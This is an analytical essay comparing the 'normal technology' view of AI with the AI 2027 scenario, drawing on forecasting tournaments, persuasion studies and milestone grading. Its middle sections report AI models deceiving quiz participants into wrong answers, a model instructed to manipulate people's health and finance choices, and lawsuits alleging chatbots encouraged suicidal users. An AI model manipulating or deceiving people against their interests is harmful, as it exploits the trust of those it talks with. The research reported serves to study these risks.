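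The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put a 15% chance on a bot winning the summer Cup (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). By 20 August, bots held first, fourth and fifth place (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported that bots finished first and second in September, the first time AI had won the Cup.

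The Cup result is more dramatic than the team comparison but is weaker evidence. With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner is always partly lucky. Only two of the spring's ten best human forecasters were among the leaders midway through the summer. The winning bots are also specialised systems that search for news, use helper agents and combine several forecasts. An ordinary Claude model with a news search added by Metaculus came 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most questions in the spring Cup, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

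A third comparison has provoked more argument. ForecastBench takes questions from economic and other data series and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them. But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It plans a new round with them.

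*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, so a system can score well by staying close to other people's estimate. Of the forecasters with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also disputes that language models have reached parity. It reports in *Not So Fast* that they have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus team comparison, where the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts and both teams answered at the same time.

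### Why a tie does not settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, so a tie does not refute them. If experts are close to the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. Alexander, who usually disagrees with the two, called this "a great test case" and said he had found no decisive refutation. He thought that if AI levelled off at the human level, this would suggest that they might be right about persuasion and research too. If it kept improving, that would suggest that AI can go far beyond people at other skills as well. He expected to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

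The tournaments are not designed to test the exact prediction. Metaculus asked about geopolitics and elections, but also about business, science, sport and other subjects. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In the spring, the bots beat the professionals on questions with a numerical answer but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the usual forms for elections and wars, though there were few questions of each type.

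A modest AI lead would also be hard to detect. In the spring, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Metaculus would need more than 300 similar questions to reduce it to 2 points. Unless the bots pull well ahead, it may take several tournaments to tell whether they are better.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people at ordinary questions. He was more cautious about conditional questions, the kind policymakers usually need answered, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did much worse on these, and the experts he consulted thought it still trailed top superforecasters.

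AI forecasts that are only as accurate as human ones can still have large effects because they are much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and it took five minutes. A team of superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars. The prediction was only about accuracy, so it could be correct even if most professional forecasters lost their customers.

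### Changing minds and causing harm

The persuasion prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, and people can usually change an opinion without losing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a safety evaluation of language models for not testing this kind of persuasion. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to the model. In others, the model tried to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure.

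AI is good at changing opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where they were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale.

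The largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models trained or instructed to pack their arguments with information became more persuasive but less accurate. This finding is serious for politics, but a person who changes sides on a policy has not necessarily acted against their own interest.

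*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the model's advice about 68% of the time and the person's about 60%. They lost more money when the model argued for wrong answers than when a person did.

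On a literal reading, these participants acted against their own interest, and AI was better than people at getting them to do so. But the stakes were small, and the participants thought they were choosing the right answer. Deceiving someone about a trivia question is much easier than persuading them to do something they know will harm them. The human persuaders also had a motive but no special training, while the prediction is about trained people.

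In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers tested AI manipulation on the more consequential subjects of public policy, finance and health, with about 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reports that a model instructed to manipulate people could change both their beliefs and their behaviour. The effects varied by subject and country, and success in one subject did not reliably predict success in another. The study did not compare the model with skilled human manipulators, so it does not show whether AI is better at manipulation than a professional fraudster.

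The most serious evidence comes from lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged suicidal users or failed to discourage them. These cases involve weeks or months of conversation with vulnerable people, which no researcher could ethically reproduce. If the allegations are true, chatbots can contribute to a person's decision to end their life. But a lawsuit has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than a manipulative person. The prediction looks wrong for small choices involving deception and remains untested for large ones.

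### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* made many more dated predictions, so it is easier to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment of the first year, concluded that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The forecasters have an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can check the main milestones.

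| Milestone in the scenario | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | About 75% in August 2025 and 81% six months later |
| Agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks | Mid-2025 | Reached in November 2025 |
| The US Defense Department signs contracts with the leading laboratory | Late 2026 | Summer 2025, with four companies |
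| AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster at the leading laboratory | Early 2026 | Plausible at Anthropic by October 2026; Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up |
| Junior programmers face a turbulent job market | Late 2026 | Young Americans' employment in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers |
| AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

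The missed forecast for SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the test was faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied that a model could legitimately score only about 84%, which is below the forecast.

The fourth row matters most because the rest of the scenario depends on it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is at least as large as the scenario's figure, but it came some months later and measures more than algorithms.

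In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. This simple calculation assumes that the early shortfall continues, but the scenario's feedback loop implies that progress will accelerate.

The authors have moved their dates in both directions. By late 2025 they expected full automation of coding about three years later than they had when they published the scenario. In April 2026, after faster progress on METR's time horizons and stronger coding agents, they moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but shifts of more than a year within a few months show that any single date deserves little weight.

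Predicting AI progress a year or so too early is also a smaller error than many others have made. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. The AI systems that match professional forecasters on elections are therefore less reliable at forecasting AI progress.

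Narayanan and Kapoor consider the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged. They add that AI companions and chatbot-related delusions took most observers by surprise, while widely predicted campaigns to manipulate elections with AI did not happen. This fits their view that capability is a poor guide to social effects. It also means that even if the technical milestones in *AI 2027* are met, the scenario's political and economic predictions need to be checked separately.

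### What could refute the normal technology thesis

Forecasts with dates can be proved wrong, so the *AI 2027* team complains that Narayanan and Kapoor offer so few. When the team asked what the world will look like in 2027, the two answered that it will look much as it did in 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 when asked. Critics can fairly ask how anyone would discover that this view was mistaken, especially as Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it seems "almost tautological" to many readers.

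Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their thesis is deliberately weak and does not depend on AI having any particular effect. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They argue that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who think the technology determines the outcome. They think human choices could lead to radically different futures, even the one described in *AI 2027*.

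That last concession weakens their answer, because if the framework is compatible with its rival's scenario, that scenario could come true without refuting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that two opposed worldviews can each seem obvious to their supporters, but this does not help, because at most one of them can be right about the pace of change.

Proponents of the normal-technology view make a stronger case when their claims are specific enough to test. They expect the world of 2027 to resemble that of 2025, which everyone can judge by the end of next year, and their prediction about forecasting could fail within two years. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Full self-improvement has still not arrived, but the acceleration at Anthropic makes that phrase look much too confident. Their earlier expectation that AI research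 would be automated gradually, without a sudden break, has held up better.

Critics also accuse sceptics of demanding a harder test whenever AI passes one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to mountaineering, where a climber reaches an apparent summit and sees a higher one behind it. A solved benchmark often does reveal what the test left out, but the comparison can justify any number of new tests unless someone specifies one in advance. They hope to do this with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for evaluating AI agents, which they want to turn into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform a field. They say that their claims about non-technical barriers would come under much more pressure if AI reached such capabilities. If agents did so in law, for example, the thesis would gain support if legal work had hardly changed several years later, and rapid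 change across the profession would count against it.

In an Asterisk conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan and Cotra looked for earlier signs of which view is right. One important sign is whether skills that AI learns in programming and games transfer to unfamiliar work with little further practice. If they soon did, one of the main limits Narayanan sees on the pace of AI progress would disappear. If each new field still needed its own data and slow trials, Cotra's case for a fast transition would be weaker.

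The joint statement in Asterisk sets a clearer test. Both sides expect high benchmark scores, so these favour neither, and both allow that AI may still fail at some mundane tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI within a decade would prove them wrong. There is no equally sharp test for their opponents, because a median date leaves half of the probability for later years. When Lifland signed, he estimated about a 50% chance that strong AGI would still not exist in 2035.
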